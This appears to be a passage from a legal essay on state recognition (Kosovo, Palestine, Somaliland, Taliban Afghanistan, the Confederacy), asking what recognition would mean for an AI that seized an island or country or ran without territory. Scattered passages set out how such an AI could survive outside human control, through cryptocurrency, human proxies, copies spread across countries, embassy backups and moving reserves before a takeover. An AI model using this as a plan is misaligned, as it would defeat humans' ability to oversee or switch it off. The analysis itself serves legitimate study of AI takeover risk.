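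Serbia tried to settle the matter in court. At its request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. In July 2010 the judges answered, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated it. They reasoned in three steps:

1. General international law has no rule against declarations of independence. The principle of territorial integrity governs relations between states, so it did not forbid the declaration.
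2. The Security Council had condemned some earlier declarations, including those of Southern Rhodesia and Northern Cyprus. It did so because of their connection with unlawful force or other serious breaches, and not because they were unilateral.
3. Resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration in 1999, did not reserve the final decision on its status to the Security Council. The authors of the declaration had also acted outside the provisional institutions that the UN had set up, so the limits on those institutions did not bind them.

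The Court answered only the narrow question it was asked. It did not say whether Kosovo was a state, or whether its recognition by other states had any legal effect. It also left open whether international law gives any group outside the colonial context a right to secede, even as a remedy for severe oppression. Declaring independence may be lawful, but that does not make the declaring entity a state. The opinion is advisory, and although Kosovo's diplomats cite it in talks with the five EU states, none has changed its position.

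An AI that declared independence on an island's behalf would probably not violate international law by doing so, but it would gain no legal status. The second step of the Court's reasoning matters more for an AI that had seized the island. If it had done so with a foreign army's help, for instance, the Security Council could condemn the declaration along with the invasion.

### Palestine, and admission to the United Nations

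Palestine has far more recognition than Kosovo but much less control of its territory. In September 2025 ten countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Australia, recognised it around the time of a UN summit. That brought the total to about 157, according to The Times of Israel's *A year after Western recognition, Palestinians see little progress toward statehood* (2026). Britain said its aim was to protect the viability of a two-state solution (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK formally recognises Palestinian State*, 2025). That is a reason to want a Palestinian state to exist, and it would hold even if Palestine did not meet the Montevideo criteria.

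The total has not moved much since then. *Palestine Gains Recognition While Losing the Land for a State* (Jaura, 2026) puts it at around 160 governments. In July 2026 Belgium's foreign minister ordered his officials to prepare a decision to recognise Palestine (Lempkowicz, 2026, *Belgium is preparing to recognize 'Palestine'*). There is also some pressure to withdraw recognition. In August the speaker of the Arab Parliament objected to any move by Slovenia to withdraw its recognition (Abdulhameed, 2026, *Arab Parliament rejects moves to revoke recognition of Palestine*). In December Marine Le Pen, the frontrunner for the French presidency, promised to revoke France's recognition if elected (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Le Pen says she’ll revoke France’s Palestine recognition if elected*). If recognition creates statehood, one French election could end Palestine's statehood in relation to France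 without any change in Palestine.

The recognitions of 2025 have changed little on the ground. *A renewed vision for Palestine* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), by an Indonesian co-host of a conference on the two-state solution, says that Israel advanced nearly 28,000 settlement units in 2025, more than double the figure for any earlier year. Jaura judges that recognition gave Palestine diplomatic standing and access to international institutions but cannot remove settlements or reunite Gaza and the West Bank under one government.

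Before most of the Western recognitions, Bertamini gave three reasons why such broad support might still matter to statehood in law. Governments make customary international law partly by what they do, and it would be odd if the law of statehood alone could never change this way. The constitutive theory is also less dangerous when most states recognise an entity and refer to objective criteria in doing so. Finally, failed states already keep their legal statehood when they no longer meet those criteria, partly because a territory without a state would be dangerous.

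The first reason needs evidence that governments believe their recognition creates statehood, which Bertamini concedes is debatable. The second seems the most persuasive, but it only makes relativity less of a problem where few states refuse recognition. The third, like the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, does little for a newcomer. None of the three would help an AI without territory much, since Palestine's supporters are backing a people with a right to self-determination in a particular land.

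Admission to the United Nations is the nearest thing to collective recognition. An applicant needs a recommendation from the Security Council, which requires at least nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States). The General Assembly must then approve the application by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes in the Assembly, and an abstention by a permanent member of the Council is not a veto.

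Palestine's bid for membership has failed at the first stage, in the Security Council. In April 2024 twelve members of the Council voted for its admission and two abstained, but the United States voted against. The following month 143 members of the Assembly, more than two-thirds, supported a resolution declaring Palestine qualified for membership, but this did not override the veto. By September 2026 the United States was refusing visas to the Palestinian delegation for a second year. The Assembly voted 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to allow Palestinian participation, according to Gulf Times' *UNGA votes for allowing Palestinian participation* (2026), and President Mahmoud Abbas spoke by recorded video.

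Kosovo would find both stages difficult. Russia supports Serbia and could veto the application in the Security Council. In the Assembly, 110 votes in favour would be enough only if no more than 55 members voted against, so at least 28 of the 83 members that do not recognise Kosovo would have to abstain or stay away.

Admission to the UN does not oblige members to recognise one another, and 23 of them still do not recognise Israel. But the Charter, including its ban on the use of force, then applies between them, as it did between Pakistan and Bangladesh. Relativity therefore matters much less in practice once an applicant is admitted, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block admission for reasons unrelated to whether the applicant is a state.

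### Somaliland, and what recognition costs

Somaliland has most of the control that Palestine lacks, but almost no states recognise it. It broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has its own currency, passport and army. Many observers consider it more stable and democratic than the rest of Somalia (Africanews, *Hundreds celebrate in Somaliland's capital after Trump comments*, 2026). Bertamini (2024) thought it met every objective element of statehood and cited it as the clearest warning against letting recognition determine statehood.

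Mereja Media's *Somaliland defections* describes an administration based in the eastern town of Las Anod that broke away from Somaliland's control in 2023 and that Somalia has accepted as a federal member state. This weakens Somaliland's argument from effective control, but it probably does not defeat its claim to statehood, since a state's borders can be unsettled.

No UN member recognised Somaliland for 34 years, until Israel did on 26 December 2025. Israel's ambassador described this as an acknowledgement of what Somaliland had built, but most of that had been in place for decades, and Somaliland had recently lost territory. A change in Israel's interests better explains the timing. JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world’s first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026) notes that Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, from which the Iranian-backed Houthis have attacked Israel.

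Israel and Somaliland each have something to offer the other. Israel has trained 50 Somaliland water engineers, and President Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi said in September that he hoped security cooperation would begin by the end of 2026. Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June, which Israel values because most countries keep their embassies elsewhere. Somalia's president alleges that Israel wants a naval base. Somaliland's officials have said they are open to hosting an Israeli base, but Abdullahi says no talks have taken place, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026).

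The recognition has not yet led other states to follow. Mohamed Haji, Somaliland's ambassador to Israel, predicts that American recognition would lead many other states to recognise Somaliland, as he says it did for Kosovo, according to وطن للأنباء's *صوماليلاند تراهن على اعتراف أميركي باستقلالها وتوسّع شراكتها مع إسرائيل*. In October 2026 Donald Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia, and crowds celebrated in Somaliland's capital, but the United States did not recognise it. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance of American recognition at 2% before 2027 and 49% before 20 January 2029, according to The Rio Times' *Somali Leader Calls Israel, Taiwan Threats* (2026). The African Union remains opposed because it fears encouraging separatists elsewhere. An AI-run breakaway island would raise the same fear, probably more strongly, because other governments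 would also have to worry about AI systems on their own territory.

Some partners want the benefits of dealing with Somaliland without the diplomatic consequences of recognising it. DP World, a port operator based in Dubai, has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the port of Berbera (The Rio Times, *Somaliland President Home From UAE Amid Row*, 2026), although the United Arab Emirates does not recognise Somaliland. Even without recognition, this has led to a dispute with Somalia, which objects to port deals made without its consent and gave the Emirati ambassador 72 hours to leave in November 2026. Taiwan has kept a representative office in Somaliland since 2020 on similarly informal terms.

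States sometimes offer money in return for recognition. In December 2009 the Pacific island state of Nauru recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Nauru had asked Moscow for $50 million in aid. The report does not establish what Russia paid, but small states do bargain in this way. *Diplomatie : pourquoi tant d'États ne reconnaissent-ils toujours pas toutes les républiques post-yougoslaves ?* (Balout, 2026) describes recognition as one of the few diplomatic weapons small countries have, and one they readily trade for benefits.

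An autonomous AI with a large income could make such offers itself. It could also offer services, such as cyber defence or running a tax system, that a small government could not easily buy elsewhere. No settled rule invalidates a recognition because aid accompanied it, but recognitions obtained this way may not last. Nauru and Tuvalu have since withdrawn their recognition of both Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and Vanuatu has withdrawn its recognition of Abkhazia. Only four UN members, including Russia, still recognise the two regions.

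### One island, three counts

A single invented case makes the tests easier to compare. An AI governs a natural island with 50,000 inhabitants. A neighbouring country still claims the island. At first one UN member recognises it as a state, then twelve, and eventually a hundred.

| Test | 1 recognition | 12 recognitions | 100 recognitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict relativity | A state for 1 UN member, not for 192 | A state for 12, not for 181 | A state for 100, not for 93 |
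| Majority threshold (97 of 193) | Not a state | Not a state | A state for everyone |
| UN admission | Not a state | Not a state | A state only once the Council and the Assembly have admitted it |
| Declaratory theory | Depends on the facts | Same answer | Same answer |

Under strict relativity, the island never becomes a state outright, however many governments recognise it. If its patrol boat stops a foreign trawler, the boat is a coastguard vessel for some governments and belongs to an armed group without public authority for the rest. Two countries in a dispute are much more likely to disagree about the island's status when a hundred states recognise it than when only one does. Relativity is most disruptive when about half of all states recognise the island, which is roughly Kosovo's position.

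A majority threshold avoids this, but small changes in the count would have oddly large effects. The ninety-seventh recognition would impose duties towards the island on 96 governments that had refused to recognise it. If a hundred states recognised the island, four withdrawals would end its statehood, and twice that many states have withdrawn recognition from Kosovo. International law contains no such threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone would justify 97 over some other number. On this test, Kosovo and Palestine are states and Somaliland is not.

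The UN test at least has a procedure. The Security Council must first recommend admission, and the neighbour that claims the island would need only one ally among the five permanent members to block the application. If the application reached the General Assembly and a hundred members voted in favour, the island would be admitted only if no more than fifty voted against, so at least 43 of the remaining 93 would have to abstain or stay away.

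Under the declaratory theory, the number of recognitions does not matter. If the AI governs effectively and independently, and the inhabitants freely chose its rule, the island was a state before any government recognised it. If the AI took the island by denying them any choice, the island is not a state on Crawford's version of the criteria, even if a hundred governments recognise it. Recognitions may be evidence of how other governments see the facts, but Nauru's case suggests that their value as evidence depends on why each government gave them.

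Even a single sponsor could help the island considerably. It could sign treaties with the island, sell it chips, open its courts and banks to it, and station troops there to deter the neighbour. It could also accept an embassy, which local police may not enter without consent. An AI might keep backup copies of itself on computers inside, although the sponsor could tell the embassy to close at any time. If the sponsor were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto sanctions against the island and any resolution calling on other states not to recognise it.

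The sponsor could not give the island a UN seat, make any other country recognise it, or cancel the neighbour's title. Relying on one protector also weakens the island's claim to independence. Turkey is still the only UN member that recognises Northern Cyprus, more than forty years after its declaration of independence, and South Africa's recognition of the Bantustans it had created persuaded almost nobody. An AI that ran on its sponsor's chips and relied on its sponsor's troops for protection would struggle to convince a second government that the island was more than the sponsor's outpost.

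## Afghanistan since 2021 and the practical goods of recognition

The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, as American troops withdrew, and have governed Afghanistan ever since. Hardly anyone disputes that Afghanistan is still a state, but almost no other government recognises the Taliban as its government. An AI that took over an existing country would be in much the same position if other governments refused to recognise it, so the Taliban's experience is a good guide to what the AI would lose.

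### The UN seat and the embassies

Afghanistan is still a member of the United Nations, but the Taliban do not represent it there. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, whom the previous government appointed, runs the mission in New York. The Taliban named their own representative in 2021, and the General Assembly's Credentials Committee, which examines each delegation's papers, has left the dispute unresolved. After 1996, when the Taliban first held Kabul and controlled most of the country, the UN also kept seating the government they had driven out.

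Infobae's *Talibanes denuncian que su exclusión del asiento afgano en la ONU* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute over Afghanistan's UN seat. Suhail Shaheen, the Taliban's nominee, claims the seat because his government controls the whole country, which is an argument from effectiveness. Faiq told the Security Council in September 2026 that control of territory is not political legitimacy. The government that appointed Faiq no longer exists, which makes his own position awkward. He did not address the General Assembly that month, the sixth consecutive year in which Afghanistan did not speak there (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*).

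An AI government could manage without its one vote out of 193 in the UN General Assembly. An exiled opponent who kept the seat and continued to speak for the country would be a bigger threat.

Embassies have been easier to get. On 3 July 2025 Russia became the first state to recognise the Taliban government. It had removed the Taliban from its list of terrorist organisations in April. TRT World's *Russia recognises Taliban rule* attributes the decision partly to the gap the Americans had left in the region and the Taliban's usefulness against the local branch of Islamic State. No other state had recognised the government by early November 2026, according to Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). But China, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates had also accepted Taliban ambassadors.

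TRT World's *Russia becomes first country to recognise Taliban government in Afghanistan* treats Russia's acceptance of a Taliban ambassador's credentials as the act of recognition. China's President Xi Jinping had also accepted a Taliban ambassador's credentials, in January 2024, yet China is not considered to have recognised the Taliban. The two acts were nearly identical but differed in what each government said it intended. A country could therefore host a working embassy from an AI government while insisting that it had not recognised that government.

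### The central bank's reserves

When the first Taliban government fell in 2001, Afghanistan's central bank had $90,000 in foreign exchange. By June 2021 it had over $10 billion in assets, mostly from foreign donors, according to *Havlish v. Taliban* (2025), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. About $7 billion of this was at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US Treasury blocked it on the day Kabul fell, and the Taliban have received none of it.

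In February 2022 the US government divided the money in two and put $3.5 billion under the control of two trustees, who moved it to a Swiss account belonging to the new Afghan Fund. The fund had grown to $3.94 billion by the end of 2024, but by the end of January 2025 it had not paid out anything on Afghanistan's behalf. The US government says it will not support returning the money until the central bank shows that it is free of political interference, has adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and accepts an outside monitor.

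The other $3.5 billion stayed in New York, where victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and of other bombings are trying to seize it. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan's Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban* notes that their court judgments against the Taliban would use up the bank's American assets several times over. The appeals court rejected their claims in August 2025, with one judge partly dissenting. It reasoned as follows:

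1. The President alone decides which states and governments the United States recognises. The State Department still lists Afghanistan as an independent state, although it recognises no government there.
2. The central bank is an agency of that state, so the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects its property from seizure.
3. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act overrides this immunity, but only for blocked assets that belong to a terrorist party or to its agency.
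4. The date that matters is the day of the blocking, 15 August 2021. The bank was not yet an agency of the Taliban, who appointed its new acting governor eight days later.

The Taliban therefore control the central bank but not its money, and their creditors cannot take the money either, because it belongs to the state. The ruling also wrongly states that no country had recognised the Taliban, although Russia had done so eight weeks earlier. This mistake illustrates the relativity problem. It made no difference because an American court follows its own government's decision on recognition, not Russia's.

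In March 2026 the full Second Circuit declined to rehear *Havlish v. Taliban*, although five judges voted for rehearing. Judge Sullivan, dissenting, accused his colleagues of confusing diplomatic recognition with immunity under a statute. He would have treated Afghanistan as a failed state. TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026), a commentary on a blog about transnational litigation, agrees that recognition alone should not settle the question. It argues that courts should also consider the international criteria of statehood, and that Afghanistan is clearly a state under this combined test. This seems the better view, since under Sullivan's approach a population could lose its savings because of who had conquered it.

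The case is still pending. Rahmati's *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion* (2026) reports that 31 states support the victims' request for a Supreme Court hearing. Faiq has asked the justices to refuse, according to Lyskawa's *Afghan UN Rep Tells Justices To Not Review Central Bank Suit* (2026). Lyskawa's *Justices Seek SG's View On $3.5B In Frozen Afghan Assets* (2026) reports that the Court invited the Solicitor General to give a view on 16 November. The Taliban did not defend against the claims in the trial court. TLB's *District Court Refuses to Let 9/11 Plaintiffs Have Afghan Central Bank Assets* calls this unfortunate, because so much depended on the facts of their control over the bank.

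If an AI took over a country with reserves in New York, the same reasoning would probably keep the money from the AI and from anyone with a judgment against it. Recognition would not guarantee the AI access to the money, however. The United States used emergency powers to block the Afghan reserves, and it can also use them against governments it recognises. In 2022 Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's reserves while continuing to recognise its government.

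### Venezuela's gold in London

Courts face a harder question when rival authorities claim to run the same central bank. The leading example is *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in December 2021. The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of gold, then worth nearly $2 billion, for the Central Bank of Venezuela. Everyone agreed that the gold belonged to the Venezuelan central bank, but President Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, had each appointed a board to run the bank, and both boards claimed the right to give instructions about the gold.

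Maduro controlled the country, and Britain still had diplomatic relations with his government. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might therefore recognise Guaidó as president in law but Maduro as president in fact. The Supreme Court disagreed. The Foreign Secretary had announced in February 2019 that Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president, and the "one voice" principle required the courts to treat that statement as conclusive. The courts also would not ask whether Guaidó's appointments were valid under Venezuelan law.

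One issue went back to a lower court, which had to decide whether to give effect to Venezuelan judgments annulling those appointments. In 2022 it refused. Guaidó won but never got the gold out of London, and at the end of that year the opposition voted to abolish his interim government.

If the British government has not said whether it recognises a government, English courts decide from the facts. In the early 1990s a judge had to decide whether Somalia's interim government could claim the proceeds of a cargo of rice. He considered whether it was the constitutional government, how much of the country it administered and how stably, what dealings Britain had with it, and how far other states recognised it. The claim failed, largely because the interim government controlled so little of Somalia.

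American law leaves judges less to decide, because under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act the Secretary of State certifies who may operate a foreign state's account. The two Afghan trustees gained control of $3.5 billion through this certification.

An AI that had taken over a country with gold in London would therefore have the best claim to that gold if the British government said nothing, because the AI's control of the country would then count in its favour. A British statement supporting exiled ministers would defeat the claim, even if those ministers governed nothing. An AI that had planned its takeover might avoid this problem by bringing the gold home beforehand.

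### Loans, bank transfers and passports

The International Monetary Fund cut off Afghanistan's access to its funds within days of the fall of Kabul, shortly before it was due to distribute new reserve assets to all its members. Afghanistan's share was roughly $450 million. The Fund explained that it follows the views of its member governments, which had not made clear whom they recognised. The World Bank also stopped its payments. It later sent money from its Afghan trust fund to UN agencies and charities, which could pay for health care and schooling without going through Taliban ministries. Donors could bypass an unrecognised AI government in the same way. That government would lose control of the money, but it would also have fewer services to pay for itself.

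Bank transfers depend less on recognition. A bank in Kabul needs an account with a larger foreign bank, called its correspondent, to send or receive dollars. Correspondents choose their own customers, and they feared breaking American sanctions because the United States has listed the Taliban as terrorists since 2002. The US Treasury issued a broad licence for dealings with Afghan state institutions in February 2022, but many banks still stayed away, and the UN flew dollar notes into Kabul to pay for its relief work. Recognition would not by itself remove the terrorist listing, so it might not bring the banks back.

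Passports have caused the Taliban less trouble. Each country decides which travel documents to accept, and it can accept one without recognizing the authority that issued it. When the Taliban resumed issuing passports in October 2021, they kept the design and name of the republic they had overthrown. An AI government could also keep the passport design and state name used by the government it replaced.

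### Dealing with governments that nobody recognises

A legislature can grant many of these goods by statute. When the United States transferred its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act to preserve almost everything else. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries, states or governments also apply to Taiwan. The Act also preserves Taiwan's capacity to sue and be sued in American courts and its ownership of property in the United States. A nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, does the work of an embassy.

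Congress could pass a similar act for an AI-run island, or for an AI without territory, and leave recognition undecided. Unrecognised administrations have also gained access to courts in other ways. One of South Africa's Bantustans, for example, did so in England by relying on authority that South Africa had delegated to it.

The Taliban have no such statute, but they collect taxes, trade with their neighbours and negotiate with governments that condemn them. In June 2026 a Taliban delegation flew to Brussels for talks with 15 EU countries about returning failed asylum seekers, according to Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* describes an April meeting in Kabul at which officials from five Central Asian countries discussed trade routes to the sea.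 Chinese companies have invested in Afghan mining, but foreign investment remains scarce, partly because the lack of recognition makes investors wary.

Withholding recognition has not changed how the Taliban govern. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* finds that the Taliban have made no significant concessions on the treatment of women or on their ties with al-Qaeda in return for their diplomatic gains. It also finds that Western contacts have fallen from about a sixth of the Taliban's annual diplomatic activity to a twentieth. The Taliban's most frequent partners are the least inclined to raise the treatment of women or ties with al-Qaeda.

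The Afghan case is weak evidence about the effects of recognition alone, because sanctions and aid cuts came at the same time, and nobody knows what the Taliban would have done if Western governments had offered recognition early on specific terms. But it suggests that an AI government with neighbours willing to deal with it could survive for years without Western recognition.

### What an AI without territory could use instead

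An AI without territory has no UN seat or central bank reserves to lose. It would mainly need to hold money, make agreements that others honor, and keep running. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that an AI agent has no government-issued identity, so it cannot open a bank account or enter a binding contract without a legal entity to sponsor it. Some of the available substitutes are better than others.

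| Good | Would it need it? | Nearest substitute | Weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN seat | No | A friendly state that speaks for it | The state can stop at any time |
| Central bank reserves | It needs savings | Cryptocurrency | Exchanges can refuse to convert it |
| IMF and World Bank loans | No, unless it plans very large investments | Its own earnings, or private lenders | It has little to offer as security |
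| Correspondent banking | Only to deal with firms that insist on ordinary money | A person or company with a bank account | The account holder can keep the money |
| Standing in court | Yes, to enforce agreements | A company that sues for it, or automatic escrow | Humans direct the company, and escrow covers only what software can check |
| Immunity in court | Yes, to prevent seizure | Copies in several countries | Each host country can seize the copy on its soil |
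| Passports | No | Human agents who have their own | The agents can quit or betray it |
| Embassies | Only as a place that police may not enter | Space in a sponsor's embassy | The sponsor can end the arrangement |

Cryptocurrency is the best of these substitutes. As Qu and colleagues explain, whoever has the cryptographic key to a wallet controls the money in it, without an identity check. Some companies already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and cloud providers that accept it are emerging. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. This is true of bitcoin, for example, but it gives less protection to holders of dollar-backed tokens, because the company that issues the tokens can usually freeze them.

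Agreements are harder to replace. Xu proposes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it once they receive proof that the work is complete. This could work well when one agent hires another to run a calculation, but it would not help much against a data centre that took a month's rent and then switched off the machine.

Governments could also shut such an AI out of commerce without deciding whether it is a legal person. The essay in Hyperdimensional proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, so that businesses could refuse to deal with criminal agents and authorities could freeze those agents' assets. It opposes a total ban, arguing that agents with no lawful way to earn a living would turn to crime. After losing access to the formal banking system, the Taliban could still tax a population, whereas an AI without territory would have to find customers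 willing to break the rules.

### Chips, electricity and protection from attack

According to Hyperdimensional, the only intrinsic limit on how far self-sustaining AI systems can spread is their need to find and pay for computing power. Computing power depends on chips and electricity, and recognition has little to do with the supply of either.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and most countries do not recognise it. China has been unable to buy the best American designs freely, although the United States recognises both the Chinese state and its government. Exporters and their governments look at who will use the chips and for what. Recognition would therefore not secure a chip supply for an AI governing an existing state, and chips might well be its tightest constraint, since hardware wears out and only a few firms can replace it. Smuggling is possible, and Southern Rhodesia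 traded for years under UN sanctions, but a chip factory is far harder to hide or copy than an oil shipment. An AI without territory could rent time on others' machines instead of buying chips, for as long as the owners were willing.

Electricity is easier to obtain. Afghanistan buys most of its supply from neighbours such as Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, which do not recognise its government. An AI government with its own power stations would depend even less on outsiders. An AI without territory pays for electricity as part of its rent.

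Protection from attack differs most between the two kinds of AI. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against any state, and Afghanistan did not lose that protection when the Taliban took over. Pakistan still carried out air strikes there in October 2025. But a foreign government that bombed a country ruled by an AI would at least have to justify the attack, for instance as self-defence, and could not do so by arguing that the country had no recognised rulers.

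An AI without territory has no such protection of its own. The Charter protects the countries that host its computers from one another, but it does not protect the AI from those countries. Spreading copies across many countries reduces that danger, provided that the hosts do not act together. Even so, the lack of this protection would probably constrain the AI most. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a bank account, and it can rely on an employee who holds a passport, but it has no substitute for territory where nobody else has the legal power to switch it off.

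## The American Civil War and the limited status of belligerent

International law once offered rebels a status short of statehood. Governments could recognise them as belligerents, with the rights and duties of war, if they fought an organised war and held territory. The Confederacy, formed by eleven southern states that tried to leave the United States in 1861, had this status for nearly all of its four years and never obtained a higher one. An AI that no government would accept as a state or a government might ask for the same treatment, especially if it had no territory and so no protection under the UN Charter.

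### Rebellion, insurgency and belligerency

According to Moir's *The Law of Internal Armed Conflict*, lawyers distinguished three stages of internal conflict by the scale of the fighting. In a rebellion, the authorities could still restore order by ordinary means. The rebels were criminals under domestic law, and international law gave them no protection.

Insurgency was a more serious challenge, in which rebels were organised well enough to threaten the government. Foreign states had to deal with whoever held the ports where their citizens traded, so they made provisional arrangements with the insurgents. The insurgents gained only the rights that a foreign state expressly granted them, and they could not stop that state's ships on the high seas.

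Recognition of belligerency treated the two sides like two states at war. Rebels could then blockade ports, search neutral ships for contraband, and borrow money and buy arms abroad. A foreign state that recognised them and stayed out of the war had to be neutral, so it could no longer help the government against them. The parent state could also recognise the rebels as belligerents, although it rarely did. Recognition implied no approval of the rebels and did not make them the country's government.

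Lauterpacht's 1947 book set four conditions:

1. There is a general armed conflict within the state, and not just local unrest.
2. The rebels occupy and administer a substantial part of its territory.
3. They observe the laws of war, through organised forces under a responsible authority.
4. Circumstances make it necessary for outside states to define their attitude to the conflict.

Lootsteen, in *The Concept of Belligerency in International Law*, gives much the same list but omits the controversial fourth condition. Chen objected that this condition left recognition to a foreign government's discretion, because the government could always claim that the war did not affect it enough. In practice, governments usually had to decide whether to recognize belligerency once a war spread to the sea and interfered with their trade. Kalpouzos (2011) notes that the number of victims was not one of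 the criteria.

The argument between the declaratory and constitutive theories also arose over belligerency. As Bartels recounts, the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote in the eighteenth century that the laws of war bound both sides once a nation had split into two independent parties. Oppenheim thought that a civil war became a war in the legal sense only through recognition. Chen objected that if rebels have no rights of war until someone recognises them, they cannot qualify for recognition by already exercising those rights properly. He also cited a British government lawyer who accepted in 1822 that the rebel authorities in Peru could capture ships at sea, although Britain had not yet fully recognised them as belligerents.

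### Lincoln's blockade and Britain's neutrality

Abraham Lincoln's government maintained that secession was void and that the Confederates were Americans in revolt, but it also wanted to cut off their trade. Foreign ships did not have to respect a domestic order closing ports that the government no longer held. They would have to respect a blockade under the laws of war, and the navy could capture ships that broke it, but a blockade presupposes a war. Lincoln proclaimed a blockade on 19 April 1861 and extended it on 27 April.

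Britain declared its neutrality on 13 May. This recognised the Confederates as belligerents by implication, since a state can be neutral only if there is a war. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Brazil made similar declarations that year. The United States complained that Britain had decided before knowing the full terms of the blockade, and in 1869 Secretary of State Hamilton Fish was still questioning whether recognition had been necessary. The British government answered that the blockade had already established that there was a war. This seems right, because the United States could not search British ships as a belligerent and also deny that it had an opponent.

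American judges faced the same contradiction in the *Prize Cases*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in March 1863. The owners of four captured ships and their cargoes were trying to recover them. One ship was the *Brilliante*, a Mexican schooner carrying flour from New Orleans, whose principal owner was the U.S. consul in Campeche. His lawyer argued that the Constitution distinguishes insurrection from war, and that the President had no power to turn one into the other. He added that Lincoln's diplomats were telling foreign governments that it was an outrage to attribute belligerent rights to the rebels. If the diplomats were correct, there was no war, and the navy had no right to take the schooner.

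The Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. It held that a civil war exists in law once a revolt has made it impossible to keep the courts open. Neither side has to declare the war, and the President's proclamation was conclusive evidence that it had begun. A government fighting a civil war can blockade rebel ports as it could those of a foreign enemy, and can treat everyone who lives in rebel territory as an enemy. The *Amy Warwick* was carrying coffee from Rio de Janeiro under the American flag, and her captain did not know about the war. Her owners denied any hostility to the government, but the Court treated the ship as enemy property because they lived in Richmond, Virginia.

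Nelson dissented for the minority in *The Prize Cases* because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make war. He objected to who had made the decision, and did not claim that rebels could never be belligerents. The majority did not accept the Confederacy as a state. The United States could use the rights of war against the Confederates and still regard them as traitors.

A country at war with an AI that held an island might likewise want to blockade the island while maintaining that the AI was merely malfunctioning software or the instrument of a crime. Proclaiming a blockade would allow it to stop foreign ships from delivering chips, but would make that position hard to maintain. It could avoid this problem by asking the Security Council to authorise the interception of ships, provided that no permanent member vetoed the request.

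### Why no state recognised the Confederacy

No foreign government recognised the Confederacy as a state. Confederate leaders had expected Britain to do so because British mills needed Southern cotton, but the mills had large stocks when the war began and later bought more from India and Egypt. William Seward, Lincoln's Secretary of State, made clear that the United States would treat recognition as a hostile act. Napoleon III of France was more sympathetic to the South, but he would not act without Britain.

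The British cabinet came closest to recognizing the Confederacy as a state in the autumn of 1862, when it discussed offering to mediate, which might have led to recognition if Washington refused. In September, however, Union troops had stopped a Confederate invasion at Antietam, which made a Confederate victory look less likely. Lincoln had also announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory, which made it harder for a British government to side with the South.

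The rule against premature recognition, which the United States had applied to Spain's American colonies, also favoured the Union. Under it, other states could not properly recognise the Confederacy while large Union armies were still in the field. How much the rule influenced the British cabinet is hard to tell, because fear of war with the United States was also a reason to withhold recognition.

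The Confederates' status as belligerents already let them buy arms and raise loans abroad. Recognition as a state would have mattered mainly if it had led to foreign intervention, as French recognition of the United States did in 1778. Without recognition, the Confederacy had no ally that could break the blockade, but the Union still needed four years to defeat it. An AI that had its own territory and could already get chips and money would likewise value recognition chiefly for the military support that might follow.

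### The *Alabama* arbitration

Neutrality proved expensive for Britain. A shipyard at Birkenhead built a warship for the Confederates, and it sailed in July 1862 even though the American minister in London had warned the British government about it. The ship took on its guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty ships before a Union warship sank it off Cherbourg in 1864.

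In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to submit the American claims to five arbitrators and set the rules they were to apply. A neutral country had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship if it had reasonable grounds to believe the ship would fight a country with which it was at peace. It also could not let a belligerent use its ports as a base for naval operations. Britain denied that these rules had been law during the war but accepted them for the arbitration.

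In September 1872, the arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They held Britain responsible for the damage done by the cruisers *Alabama* and *Florida*, and by the *Shenandoah* after it left Melbourne. They rejected a much larger American claim for the cost of prolonging the war.

The award is a useful precedent for cases in which an AI uses a country's data centres to attack someone else. Britain had no part in the attacks, but it was liable because it had been warned and had not done enough. A government that ignored a warning about an AI on its servers might face a similar claim. The victim would not first have to recognise the AI as a belligerent. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

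### Cuba and *The Three Friends*

In 1895 Cubans rose against Spanish rule. President Grover Cleveland acknowledged the revolt and warned Americans to obey the neutrality laws, but he did not recognise the rebels as belligerents (parties to a war). In November 1896 customs officers in Florida seized a steamer, the *Three Friends*, suspecting that its owners had armed it to help the rebels. An American statute prohibited arming a ship for the service of any foreign "colony, district, or people" against a country at peace with the United States. The owners argued that the statute did not apply because the United States had not recognised the rebels as belligerents.

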